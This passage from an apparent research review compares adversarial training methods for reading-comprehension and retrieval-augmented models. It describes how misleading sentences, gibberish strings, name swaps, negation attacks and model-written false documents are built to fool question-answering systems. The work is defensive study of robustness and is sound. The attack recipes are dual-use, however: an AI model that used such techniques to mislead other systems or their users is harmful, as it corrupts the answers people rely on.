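AddAnyExtend accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on the last three sets. Its texts are strings of unconnected words, like those the method generates for training. One training text generated for ERNIE 2.0 was "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality", from which the model took "lighter quality" as its answer. The two kinds of text come from different search procedures, but AddAnyExtend is close to a new variant of what the model saw in training.

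AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns are better tests of protection against a new type of attack, and the method's advantage over AddSentDiverse on them is small. Much of that advantage comes from QANet, which lost about 4 points on each set after AddSentDiverse training. For the three pretrained models, the average gain on these two sets was 2.2 points with the method and 1.7 with AddSentDiverse. AddSentDiverse scored higher in three of the six comparisons, the method scored higher in two, and one was a tie. Liu and colleagues give no error margins, so the half-point difference in average gain may be due to chance.

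The method helped less on AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, even relative to the room for improvement. Models without adversarial training already scored around 80 on these two sets, but the method closed only about 10% of the gap to the score on unaltered questions on AddAnsCtx and 23% on AddNegAns, compared with 43% on AddAnyExtend and 80% on AddAny.

The method did worst on AddSent, where it recovered 13% of the gap. After five rounds of searching for weaknesses in this way, ERNIE 2.0 still scored 70.8 on AddSent, compared with 92.5 on unaltered questions. AddSentDiverse naturally has an advantage on this test, but a general search for weaknesses should still have found something close to AddSent, which was the best-known attack on reading-comprehension models.

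Protection seems to have transferred better in the other direction. For the three pretrained models, AddSentDiverse raised scores on AddAny by 28.6 points, almost as much as the model-driven method (29.1), although it contains none of AddAny's gibberish. This makes sense if a model can reject gibberish for being ungrammatical but has to check names and dates to reject a well-formed false sentence.

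The gains on AddAny may have another explanation. Jia and Liang found that AddAny's strings often fail against models other than their target, so they might also lose some of their effect once retraining has changed the model. Retraining does not always have this effect, since QANet's AddAny score did not rise after AddSentDiverse training. Running the AddAny search again on each retrained model would show how much of the protection is real, but Liu and colleagues do not describe doing this.

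All five test sets insert text into the passage, which is also the only kind of attack the generator can produce. The results therefore don't measure protection against misspellings, reworded questions or any other new family of attacks, and Si and colleagues' experiments on exam questions give little reason to expect such protection.

The results of combined training support the method better. On AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, the two BERT models each scored more than 2 points higher with both kinds of training than with either alone, so they evidently learned something from the generated texts that they had not learned from AddSentDiverse. ERNIE 2.0 did not benefit in the same way, and more than two-thirds of its improvement over AddSentDiverse alone came from AddAnyExtend. A useful control would have combined AddSentDiverse with a second hand-designed attack, to test whether the search helps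 beyond adding variety.

### What the search contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and retrained BERT-base. Its average score over the five test sets was 59.0 without adversarial training and 73.0 with the full method. The average fell to 64.1 without L_a, which promotes a false answer inside the inserted text, to 70.9 without L_c, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, and to 69.7 without the similarity term.

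Much of the benefit therefore comes from searching for misleading answers, and inserting words that only lower the correct answer's probability would not have worked as well. This fits their finding that more than two-thirds of the wrong answers lie at least partly within the inserted text. But they report only averages for these experiments, and most of the method's gain came from AddAny and AddAnyExtend, so we cannot tell which part of the loss, if any, helps against less familiar attacks.

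They attribute the method's breadth to its more varied training texts. They plotted each misleading text by its similarity to the answer sentence and its similarity to the question. AddSentDiverse overlapped mainly with AddSent and AddAny, while the generated texts covered a wider area. This is a reasonable explanation of the results on AddAnyExtend, and the 3.3-point drop without the similarity term supports it.

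Liu and colleagues say that the wider spread partly explains the improvement, and the results on AddSent show why it cannot be the full explanation. In about half of the batches, the search pulled the inserted text towards the question, where AddSent's sentences lie, yet the method gained little on AddSent. The similarity measure adds up word vectors, so it ignores word order. A false sentence and a random shuffle of its words therefore have the same place on the map, but a model may need different skills to resist them.

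The generator is also limited to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which it chooses from a vocabulary of at most 200, drawn mainly from frequent words and words related to the question and passage. This still allows about 10^23 strings per question. But the AddAnsCtx text that Liu and colleagues print has 19 words, and their AddSent example has 13, so the generator could not have produced either. Even for text that fits within ten tokens, the loss does not reward grammar.

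When Liu and colleagues ran this loop for up to 14 rounds on BERT-base, most of the improvement came in the first four or five. They suggest that the search finds it harder to mislead the model in later rounds, and expect better searches and more meaningful texts to help. After five rounds, BERT-base still scored about 15 points lower on the adversarial sets than on ordinary questions, so the generator had run short of effective attacks while the model was still vulnerable.

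No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared. Later research has mostly replaced the generator with one that writes more natural text.

### From gibberish to sentences

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) also searches among vectors, but it starts with a complete false sentence. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", the starting sentence is "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." A neural network encodes this sentence as a vector, the search adjusts the vector, and a second network turns it back into words, following the grammatical structure of the starting sentence. The resulting sentence, "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", changed the reading-comprehension model's answer from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump.

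T3 also does more to narrow the gap between mixtures and words. During the search, it divides the scores that determine the weights by a number called the temperature, which it gradually lowers. In the three-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would raise the weight of "engine" from 0.68 to more than 0.99. By the end of the search, the mixture is almost a real word, so replacing it with that word changes little.

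The grammar is still imperfect. Cao and colleagues asked people to rank passages altered by three attacks, and T3's were the least natural, with an average rank of 2.64. Their own attack, TASA, which combines synonym swaps with a false sentence, averaged 1.83. But the annotators judged that only 79.1% of TASA's passages still supported the correct answer. Some of the shortfall is probably annotator error, since T3 leaves the original passage intact and still scored only 85.9%.

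Such passages can change which answer is correct or make the question unanswerable, and retraining with the old answer as the target then teaches the model to misread. Gibberish, such as ERNIE 2.0's "lighter quality" example, is very unlikely to do either. More natural attacks are therefore more useful for training only if something checks that the original answer is still correct.

### Training the attacker as well

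The closest successor for question answering comes from Beihang University and Baidu. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, use two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One is a reader, Llama 2, which answers questions from a list of retrieved documents. The other is an attacker, based on Mistral, which writes fluent false documents. After some ordinary training for the reader, each round goes as follows:

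1. The attacker writes several false documents for each question, using a real document as a model.
2. The program gives the reader one false document at a time and calculates how unlikely the reader then considers the correct answer.
3. The attacker trains to prefer its most misleading document to its least misleading one.
4. The program mixes new false documents with the real ones and shuffles the list. The reader trains to give the correct answer anyway.

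In step 4, the reader's loss also includes a penalty, weighted at 0.2, for giving different answer probabilities on the attacked list than on the original. This resembles the steadiness training that Dai and colleagues used with image classifiers.

Unlike the attacker in the Baidu method of 2020, this one improves from round to round and has no short length limit or 200-word vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues tested the reader on lists of five real and five false documents, with the false ones written by models other than the training attacker. Two rounds of training raised the reader's average F1 score on three sets of questions by 3.9 points when Mixtral-8×7B wrote the false documents, by 2.4 when the larger Mixtral-8×22B did, and by 4.1 when Llama 3 70B did. The protection therefore carried over to false documents from other models, although the type of attack remained the same.

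On PopQA, a question set not used in training, the reader scored 44.7 before the adversarial rounds and 54.1, 48.6 and 52.1 after the first, second and third. All three scores are improvements, but the swings between rounds are large enough to suggest that chance considerably affects any single result. On the other question sets, performance levelled off after two or three rounds, even sooner than in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

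Zhu and colleagues also tried removing the penalty for inconsistent probabilities, so that the reader simply retrained on the attacked lists. After two rounds, its average on the three main question sets was 0.2 points lower than before the adversarial training. With the penalty, it was 3.9 points higher. A penalty weight of 0.5 was too strong and left the average 1.8 points lower. In this system, the benefit of generating attacks depended on how the reader learned from them. Liu and colleagues' loop has no such penalty, which may be one reason for its modest gains on less familiar attacks, though nobody has tested this.

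Some of the false documents probably contradict the real ones outright, as the false claims in *MisleadQA* did. A language model can then succeed by recalling the answer from its earlier training. Such recall may be useful in a search engine, but it is not evidence of better reading. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes the same attacker–reader loop as part of a larger AI search system.

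### Strong models as attack writers

Language models now write convincing misleading text without special training, so researchers can also generate many passages and keep the ones that work best. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write four kinds of passage: those that discuss a closely related topic, describe a hypothetical situation, deny a false answer, or suggest that a false answer might be right. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a passage on a related topic gives the birth date of his son Robert, which is very close to AddSent but in natural English.

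They also collected misleading passages from search results. To address the fairness problem, a separate model filtered out any passage that contained or implied the correct answer. They then measured how distracting each passage was by telling a language model to answer only if the passage contained the answer. A passage's distracting effect is 1 minus the probability that the model declines to answer.

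Fine-tuning on the most distracting passages gave up to 7.5% better accuracy than fine-tuning on conventional data. The distraction scores also correlated strongly between different language models, so a passage that exposes a weakness in one model is often useful for others. This approach combines both sides of Liu and colleagues' argument, since people list the kinds of attack and the model's failures determine which examples matter.

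Protection still depends on what the training covers. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that models trained with distracting documents handled the same kind of noise better, but not necessarily longer lists of documents or a weaker ranking step.

The benefits may also shrink as models improve. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared simple training on randomly chosen search results with a method that penalises uneven performance across different sets of documents. The penalty raised the average exact match from 41.1 to 46.7 with Llama 2 7B, but lowered it from 48.3 to 46.9 with the newer Llama 3 8B. The penalty that made ATM work for Llama 2 may therefore do little for its successors. However, Ding and colleagues tested ordinary search results and trained no attacker, so the newer model might still need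 help against deliberate deception.

### Attacks that keep up with the model

Liu and colleagues repeat their search after each round of retraining because old attacks may stop working. The best evidence for this choice comes from work on mathematics problems. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model as both attacker and solver. The model attempts a problem eight times, writes two plausible but misleading hints, and then attempts the problem eight more times with each hint. The reward for a hint is the fall in the success rate. If the model solves the problem seven times out of eight without the hint and three times with it, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the model fails every attempt without a hint, the reward cannot be positive, so the attacker learns mostly from problems that the model can solve but gets wrong when misled.

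This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 58.0, with no hints in the tests. Two standard training methods with the same computing budget reached 52.1 and 53.7. Hints written in advance, even by the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than hints that evolved with the model. Zhang and colleagues think that fixed hints stop being useful once the model has learned not to be misled by them.

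*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that using stronger models to generate wrong answer options for training did not reliably give better results than using the target model itself. It suggests this is because a model's own wrong options lie closer to the boundary between what it gets right and wrong. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker together with a varied set of defending language models, and reports that the defenders became more robust as training went on.

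Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on changes that its training had not included. On mathematics problems with altered wording or structure, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.2%. The damage from irrelevant text fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on their measure in general-knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 in science questions, but stayed at about 3 in school mathematics problems.

These results look better than Liu and colleagues' gains on AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, and altering the problem itself is arguably a new family of attack. But this comparison omits the two standard training methods. The higher accuracy on altered problems may therefore come partly from the training's improvement of the model's mathematics rather than from resistance to being misled.

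## Training against a diagnosed weakness

Unlike the search used by Liu and colleagues at Baidu, a diagnosis identifies the fault behind a model's errors, such as giving too little weight to the names in a question. If several types of attack exploit the same fault, correcting it might protect the model against all of them, including types that nobody has invented yet.

### Swapping the names in a question

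Welbl and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea. One of their passages describes how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When the question asked for Fort Caroline's new name, BERT-large answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of that answer rose to 99%. The passage does not mention Oppenheimer, so the model should have responded that the question has no answer.

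Their program replaces each name with another of the same type, though in this case it evidently took the fort for a person. It draws on an average of 5,126 names per type, collected from the Wikipedia passages in the training set. Let x be the original question and passage, x′ the version with the altered question, and ŷ the model's answer to the original. The attack succeeds if

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

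This criterion is strict, so the error rates leave out some failures. A model that repeats its answer with slightly less confidence has made the same mistake but isn't counted. The error rates also include some false alarms. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful name swaps and found that 16 were ungrammatical, made no sense or left the right answer unchanged.

The defence adds altered questions to the training data, with "no answer" as the target. The total loss is

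L(ordinary questions) + λ L(altered questions),

where λ is 0.25. Welbl and colleagues produced the altered questions in two ways, by swapping names at random and by searching for swaps that defeated the current model. The results for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, with the largest search budget in the tests, were:

| Measure | No defence | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, names from the training list | 54.7% | 18.9% | 28.3% |
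| Error rate, unseen names | 51.7% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| F1 on answerable questions | 77.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 76.0% | 80.7% | 77.1% |

All the test questions were about articles that the models had not trained on. Altered questions with names from the training list were therefore new examples of the same attack, while those with unseen names were a new variant. The models kept most of their protection against the new variant, so they had not simply memorised the names on the training list.

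They may still have learned a narrow rule. A random name from Wikipedia usually has nothing to do with the passage, so a model could succeed by refusing any question that contains a name missing from the passage. This rule works for Oppenheimer, but it would fail if the question asked for the new name of St. Augustine, a Spanish settlement mentioned in the same passage.

The random-swap defence also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points. This loss offset the gain on unanswerable questions, so F1 on the whole test set stayed at 76.5. The undefended model would be better for someone whose questions nearly always have an answer.

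### Why random swaps worked better than the search

Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the examples found by searching for its mistakes, although such examples ought to be more useful for training than random name swaps. The search used in training was also weak, making one swap and trying at most 32 names, while the test search could make up to six swaps and try 256 names at each step.

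Another possible explanation is that random swaps made the model more likely to respond "no answer", which makes it harder to defeat with this attack even if it reads names no more carefully. The SQuAD 2.0 results fit this explanation, but the NewsQA results do not. On NewsQA, random swaps cut the error rate from 37.3% to 20.8%, while F1 on answerable questions rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6. Searched swaps cut the error rate only to 29.1% and lowered that F1 score to 50.4.

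The search may also have picked out bad training examples. It looks for altered questions that make the model more confident of its original answer, but for some of these that answer is still correct, and labelling them unanswerable teaches the model to misread. One swap of ordinary words in the sample changed "annual" to "every year". About 5% of the successful name swaps also left the answer unchanged.

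With unseen names, the advantage of random swaps shrank from 9 points to 3 on SQuAD 2.0 but grew from 8 to 11 on NewsQA. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from knowing what kind of example to make, and searching for the model's own failures made the training less effective. A stronger search might change this. In the later work on mathematics problems, training with misleading hints that evolved with the model worked better than training with fixed ones.

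### From names to false sentences

AddSent changes the passage but not the question, so it is a new type of attack for a model trained on name swaps. Training on random name swaps raised BERT-large's F1 score from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent, but exact match on AddOneSent rose by only 0.1 points.

These gains are modest, but most of the cross-family pairings in Si and colleagues' experiments on exam questions produced losses. The diagnosis also explains why the training should give some protection. Most of the AddSent failures that Jia and Liang examined involved a changed name, so a model that checks names more carefully should be misled less often. Refusing questions whose names are missing from the passage would not help on AddSent, because the name in the question usually appears in the original passage. The model therefore seems to have learned something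 about which name goes with which answer.

Welbl and colleagues also ran a test that involves no attack at all. They trained BERT-base on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can get these right by picking out the only number. The test passages contained several numbers, dates or people, so this shortcut no longer worked. The F1 scores were:

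| Type of answer | Biased training data | Biased data and random swaps | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Swapping names makes the shortcut unreliable during training, because the only number in the passage is no longer always the right answer. Training this way recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost points. When Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with an older split of the data, the gain was still 10.0 points for numbers, but it fell to 2.4 for dates and 0.3 for people.

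BERT and RoBERTa shared weaknesses much more often than they shared particular adversarial examples, which also supports training against faults instead of individual examples. RoBERTa was less vulnerable than BERT, with an error rate of 34.5%. On the questions where the search succeeded against RoBERTa, a new search also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time, but the exact wording that worked on RoBERTa worked on BERT only 17.5% of the time.

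### Unanswerable questions written by people

Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to resemble answerable ones. Training on these questions should have a similar effect to training on name swaps, but the examples are more varied and natural. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training protects models against inserted sentences.

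They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a version of BERT designed for marking spans, on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0. They then attacked answerable questions with a false sentence much like AddOneSent's. The F1 scores under attack were:

| Model | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, must give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
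| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Many of the new errors that made training on unanswerable questions seem harmful at first were "no answer" responses. On 15% to 21% of all questions, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the right answer before the attack and "no answer" after it. The model apparently detected that the false sentence did not answer the question, but it did not select the answer from the true sentence.

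Tran and colleagues then made the models give their best answer other than "no answer" (last column). The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 now scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than the others under attack and almost the same on unaltered questions. The same approach raised average scores under attack by 2.9 to 5.2 points on four other question sets. On a fifth, HotpotQA, the average was 2.9 points lower, mainly because SpanBERT did badly there even without an attack.

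This remedy requires knowing that every question has an answer. A customer-support chatbot may get questions that have none, so it needs the option to refuse. The result still matters for interpreting Welbl and colleagues' AddSent scores, because their model could also refuse to answer and may have rejected more false sentences than its F1 score indicates.

Tran and colleagues suspected that the models judged whether a question was answerable by looking only at the sentence that shared the most words with it. To exploit this, they designed a new attack that repeats the question's wording with "not" before an adjective and adds a false answer, as in "base64 choice is typically left not independent". F1 fell from 84.8 to 24.2 for BERT, from 78.1 to 21.0 for RoBERTa and from 87.3 to 28.6 for SpanBERT.

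So the protection did not extend to every inserted sentence. These figures come from models that were allowed to refuse, and on about 40% of all questions they switched from a right answer to "no answer". On another fifth, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so forcing an answer would probably recover only part of the loss. Tran and colleagues report no negation test for models trained on the original SQuAD, so it is unclear whether the unanswerable questions created this weakness or failed to remove it.

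The choice of unanswerable examples also matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, studied small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. They trained one set of classifiers on unanswerable questions with their original passages, such as a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc, and another set on the same questions with the passages deleted. On new SQuAD articles, they measured how often a classifier ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Keeping the passages raised this figure from 92.3% to 94.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 90.4% to 93.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

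The experiment suggests that easy negative examples are a poor substitute for realistic ones. It does not show that near-misses taught the classifiers to compare meanings, because deleting the passage changes its length as well as its content. Random names like Oppenheimer may also be too easy, and a name from elsewhere in the same passage would make a harder example.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, made 4,000 examples of that kind. They added another 4,000 in which they replaced the passage with a similar one that came from the same article but did not contain the answer. Training on all 8,000 raised BERT-large's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 from 81.9 to 84.4. The researchers did not test this model on AddSent.

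### Noise in word vectors

The main subject of that paper is a method that specifies neither an attack nor a fault. It shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that makes the model's answer worse, then trains the model on both the original and the shifted input. The shift is

r = ε g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, ‖g‖ is its length and ε sets the size of the shift.

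For example, suppose the input is a single word with the vector (0.6, 0.8), the gradient is (3, −4), and ε is 0.01. The gradient has length 5, so r is (0.006, −0.008) and the shifted vector is (0.606, 0.792), which may not match any real word. The method never turns shifted vectors back into words, so every attack on text belongs to a family the model didn't see in training.

The noise improved ordinary accuracy. It raised BERT-large's F1 on SQuAD from 91.4 to 92.2 and BERT-base's from 88.7 to 90.2, and it added 1.9 percentage points for both models on RACE, the set of English exam questions. Yang and colleagues found larger gains on questions and passages with many rare words. They suggest the noise refines the vectors of words that seldom appear in training.

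Their best version scored 63.5 on AddSent, compared with 61.0 for ordinary BERT-large. They attribute the gain mostly to better reading in general and conclude that the noise does not defend against such attacks. The noise closed about 6% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent, but more than 10% on ordinary questions.

Two years later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) got a better result in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, using RoBERTa-base and calculating the noise in two steps instead of one. F1 on AddSent rose from 59.7 to 63.2, while the score on ordinary questions rose only from 91.5 to 92.1. They also tried PQAT, a version that shifts every occurrence of a word in the same way, with separate shifts for passages and questions. It reached 64.7 on AddSent and 92.3 on ordinary questions. That closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score on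 AddSent and 9% on ordinary questions, so this time the noise seems to have given a little protection beyond the general improvement.

One possible reason is that PQAT shifts the vector for "rock" differently in the question than in the passage. The two vectors then match less closely, which may make the model rely less on repeated words. The experiments do not test this explanation.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2022) used a different source of noise in *Learning Invariant Representation Improves Robustness for MRC Models*. These models normally switch off some internal connections at random during training. Yu and colleagues ran each example through the model twice, with different connections switched off, and penalised differences between the two answers and between the internal representations. They tested the models against six attacks on RACE, including misspellings, reworded questions,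 false sentences and new answer options.

Averaged over those attacks, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for BERT, 2.5 for ALBERT (a more compact relative) and 1.0 for RoBERTa. Improvement across so many families is rare in this field. But accuracy on the unaltered test questions rose by similar amounts (1.7, 1.7 and 1.1 points). The models had become slightly better at reading comprehension in general, with little sign of extra protection against attacks.

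### Constraints and second opinions

Some researchers change the model itself to address the diagnosed weakness. *KAR*, an earlier system that Yang and colleagues (2019) used for comparison, receives information about related words from WordNet, the dictionary database. Its F1 score fell by 23.4 points on AddSent, compared with 30.4 for BERT-large, but it started from a lower ordinary score (83.5 against 91.4) and scored slightly lower than BERT-large on AddSent too. AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet, so the comparison may favour KAR. Wang and Bansal's synonym and antonym inputs, which also use WordNet, had helped only a little without adversarial training.

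*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a more direct approach. An ordinary model first assigns a probability to each possible answer. A set of functions then checks each answer against linguistic rules, and the method favours answers that satisfy them. A useful rule against AddSent would require the names around an answer to match the names in the question.

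*Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) builds such a rule into the model's design. The model breaks the question and the passage into small units and looks for the best match between them, so it can reject a match when two names do not correspond. It trains only on ordinary SQuAD questions. The paper reports that constraining the matches improved performance on kinds of data absent from training, including adversarial data. This protection needs no attack examples, but someone still has to decide what must match, and a rule about names would not catch a false sentence that keeps all the names and changes a verb.

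*Using calibrator to improve robustness in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Jin and Wang, 2022) starts from a different diagnosis. When RoBERTa-large gave a poor answer, its top ten candidates included a better one almost 90% of the time, so the fault seemed to lie in how the model ranked its answers. This agrees with Tran and colleagues' finding that models often ranked a good answer second, behind a refusal.

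Jin and Wang left the model unchanged and trained a small separate program, called a calibrator, to choose among the ten candidates. It uses features such as their probabilities and lengths, along with the model's internal representations. They tested it on four of Maharana and Bansal's attacks:

| Attack | F1 without the calibrator | Gain, calibrator trained on ordinary questions | Gain, calibrator also trained on 2,000 examples of the attack |
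|---|---|---|---|
| Several false sentences | 54.1 | +0.5 | +13.6 |
| Correct answer hidden in a false sentence | 69.5 | +0.4 | +12.4 |
| Answer sentence removed | 65.0 | +6.0 | +10.7 |
| Reworded question | 45.8 | +0.5 | +8.9 |

The diagnosis applied to all four attacks, but the calibrator needed examples of each one. Without them, it helped substantially only when the answer sentence was missing. The right response in that case is always "no answer", which the calibrator may have recognised by its length. All of these gains may be somewhat overstated, because Jin and Wang report results for the best set of features on each test.

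### When a diagnosis is general enough

AddSent is the one attack that many of these studies share, although Tran and colleagues used their own version. AddSentDiverse, included for comparison, is the only method in the table that trained on inserted sentences.

| Training | Model | Change in F1 on unaltered questions | Change in F1 on AddSent or a close equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random name swaps | BERT-large | +0.7 | +4.3 |
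| Human-written unanswerable questions, must give an answer | RoBERTa | −0.1 | +4.6 |
| Noise in word vectors, 2019 | BERT-large | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Noise in word vectors, 2021 | RoBERTa-base | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| PQAT | RoBERTa-base | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| Consistency between two runs | BERT-base | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| AddSentDiverse | BERT-base | −0.3 | +19.6 |

The comparison is rough. The studies scored AddSent differently, so undefended RoBERTa-base got 59.7 in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 75.3 in Yu and colleagues'. The unaltered questions also differ, coming from SQuAD 2.0 for the name swaps and from the original SQuAD for the other rows. But the difference between AddSentDiverse and everything else is too large for these inconsistencies to matter much. For anyone who expects a particular attack, it still makes sense to train on something close to it.

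More surprisingly, training against a diagnosed weakness did not clearly protect better against AddSent than training with untargeted noise. The evidence for diagnosis comes more from the other tests, particularly the improvement on biased data, where there was no attack to recognise. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would train the same model with name swaps in one experiment and noise in another, then test both versions on misspellings, reworded questions and inserted sentences.

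Training against a diagnosed weakness seems most likely to protect against other attacks when the model has been neglecting information that any reader needs and that different attacks exploit in different ways. Names fit this description, since swapped names in questions and false sentences in passages both work on a model that neglects names. There is no reason to expect training on names to help with misspellings. It could even make a model less willing to accept "JFK" in a question when the passage has "John F. Kennedy", which would correct overstability but cause oversensitivity. The drop in F1 on answerable questions suggests this risk, though Welbl and colleagues did not test reworded names.

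The training examples must also not introduce a new shortcut. If every question with a strange name is unanswerable, a model can identify unanswerable questions by the name alone. Adding examples in which a changed name does not affect the answer, and keeping the original answer as the target, would make this shortcut harder to exploit.

Researchers find weaknesses by studying known attacks, so a diagnosis may be no more than a list of those attacks. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, for example, sorted 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small made on AddSent and identified negation in 40.4% of them and swapped names in 29.9%. They then trained ELECTRA-base with extra attention to each fault. Ordinary training on AddSent gave an exact match score of 88.4 on AddSent, which rose to 88.9 with the negation method and 89.9 with the method for names. Both the diagnosis and the test came from the same attack,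 so these gains are not evidence of protection against other attacks. The negation method also gave the smaller improvement, although negation was supposedly the more common fault, perhaps because a negation in a failed example did not necessarily cause the failure.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered the language model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. Training on questions with irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%, but this result is similarly limited because it was measured on the same diagnostic test that had revealed the problem.

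The objection is weaker against Welbl and colleagues. Their diagnosis came from an attack on questions, but training against that attack also helped on passages with false sentences and on biased data. The objection is weaker still against Tran and colleagues, who built their negation attack from a theory of how models classify questions as unanswerable. Their diagnosis led to an attack that worked, so researchers can sometimes find a weakness before anyone has exploited it.

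But the theory concerned a fault in models already trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions. Correcting one weakness may leave another that researchers have to diagnose separately, and nobody has shown that there are fewer weaknesses than attacks.

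## Studies in which people write the attacks

People can try to fool a model without a list of attacks or a diagnosis of its weaknesses. If a question about names doesn't work, they can try dates, negation or arithmetic, and they see at once whether the new question fools the model. Training on their questions might therefore protect a model against a wider range of attacks than any single procedure can produce.

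In these studies, a writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then answers the question, and the writer succeeds if the model gets it wrong. Other people check at least some of the questions to make sure a careful reader could answer them. According to one passage, the accepted length of the Rhine was once 1,230 km, but in 2010 somebody discovered an error, and the Dutch authorities now give 1,232 km. A writer asked "What was the correct length of the Rhine in kilometers?" and the model answered 1,230. The example comes from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), the second of two studies led by Max Bartolo of University College London.

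The writers can ask almost anything, but they cannot change the passage, so they cannot add a misleading sentence as AddSent does. They also write new questions instead of altering existing ones, so their questions are adversarial examples in a slightly looser sense than before.

### Writing against weaker and stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write questions about SQuAD passages that BiDAF, BERT-large or RoBERTa-large would answer wrongly. They collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions for each model. A writer beat the model if its answer scored 40 F1 or less against the writer's own, and had to keep trying until that happened. Writers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%.

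The questions were much less literal than ordinary ones. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The on-screen instructions told the writers to avoid words from the passage, so they did not come up with this approach entirely by themselves.

By design, each opponent got every question in its own set wrong. But when Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with a different random starting point, it scored 26.7 F1 on the questions that had defeated the first copy. Some of the failures were therefore peculiar to one copy of the model, and 26.7 is the fair baseline for judging adversarial training. The F1 scores for RoBERTa were:

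| Training data | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and questions against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD and questions against BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD and questions against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

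Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, a far weaker model, improved it about four-fifths as much as training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Different models evidently share many weaknesses, so such questions remain useful after a better model replaces the one they were written against. The training also did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. BiDAF itself improved only from 21.3 to 24.4 on the questions written against it, so a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit.

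The four test sets are similar, though. The three adversarial ones used the same interface, instructions and kind of crowdworker, and differ only in the model that the crowdworkers tried to fool. DROP is a better test of transfer. Another team collected its questions, many of which ask for comparisons, and had the writers try to fool BiDAF. RoBERTa scored 55.4 on part of DROP after training on just 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, compared with 39.4 after training on 10,000 from SQuAD. That is a large gain on adversarial questions from a different source, although both sets were written to fool the same model.

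RoBERTa trained only on adversarial questions did worse on SQuAD when people had written those questions against a stronger model. It scored 80.0 after training on questions written against BiDAF, 75.1 on those written against BERT and 72.1 on those written against RoBERTa, compared with 82.8 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that writers facing a stronger model move further away from the kind of question people normally ask.

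Flawed questions may also have contributed. Bartolo and colleagues had three other people answer each validation and test question, and removed the question if none of their answers matched the question writer's. This removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. They did not check every training question this way, so the training sets probably contain many flawed questions too.

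### A randomised comparison

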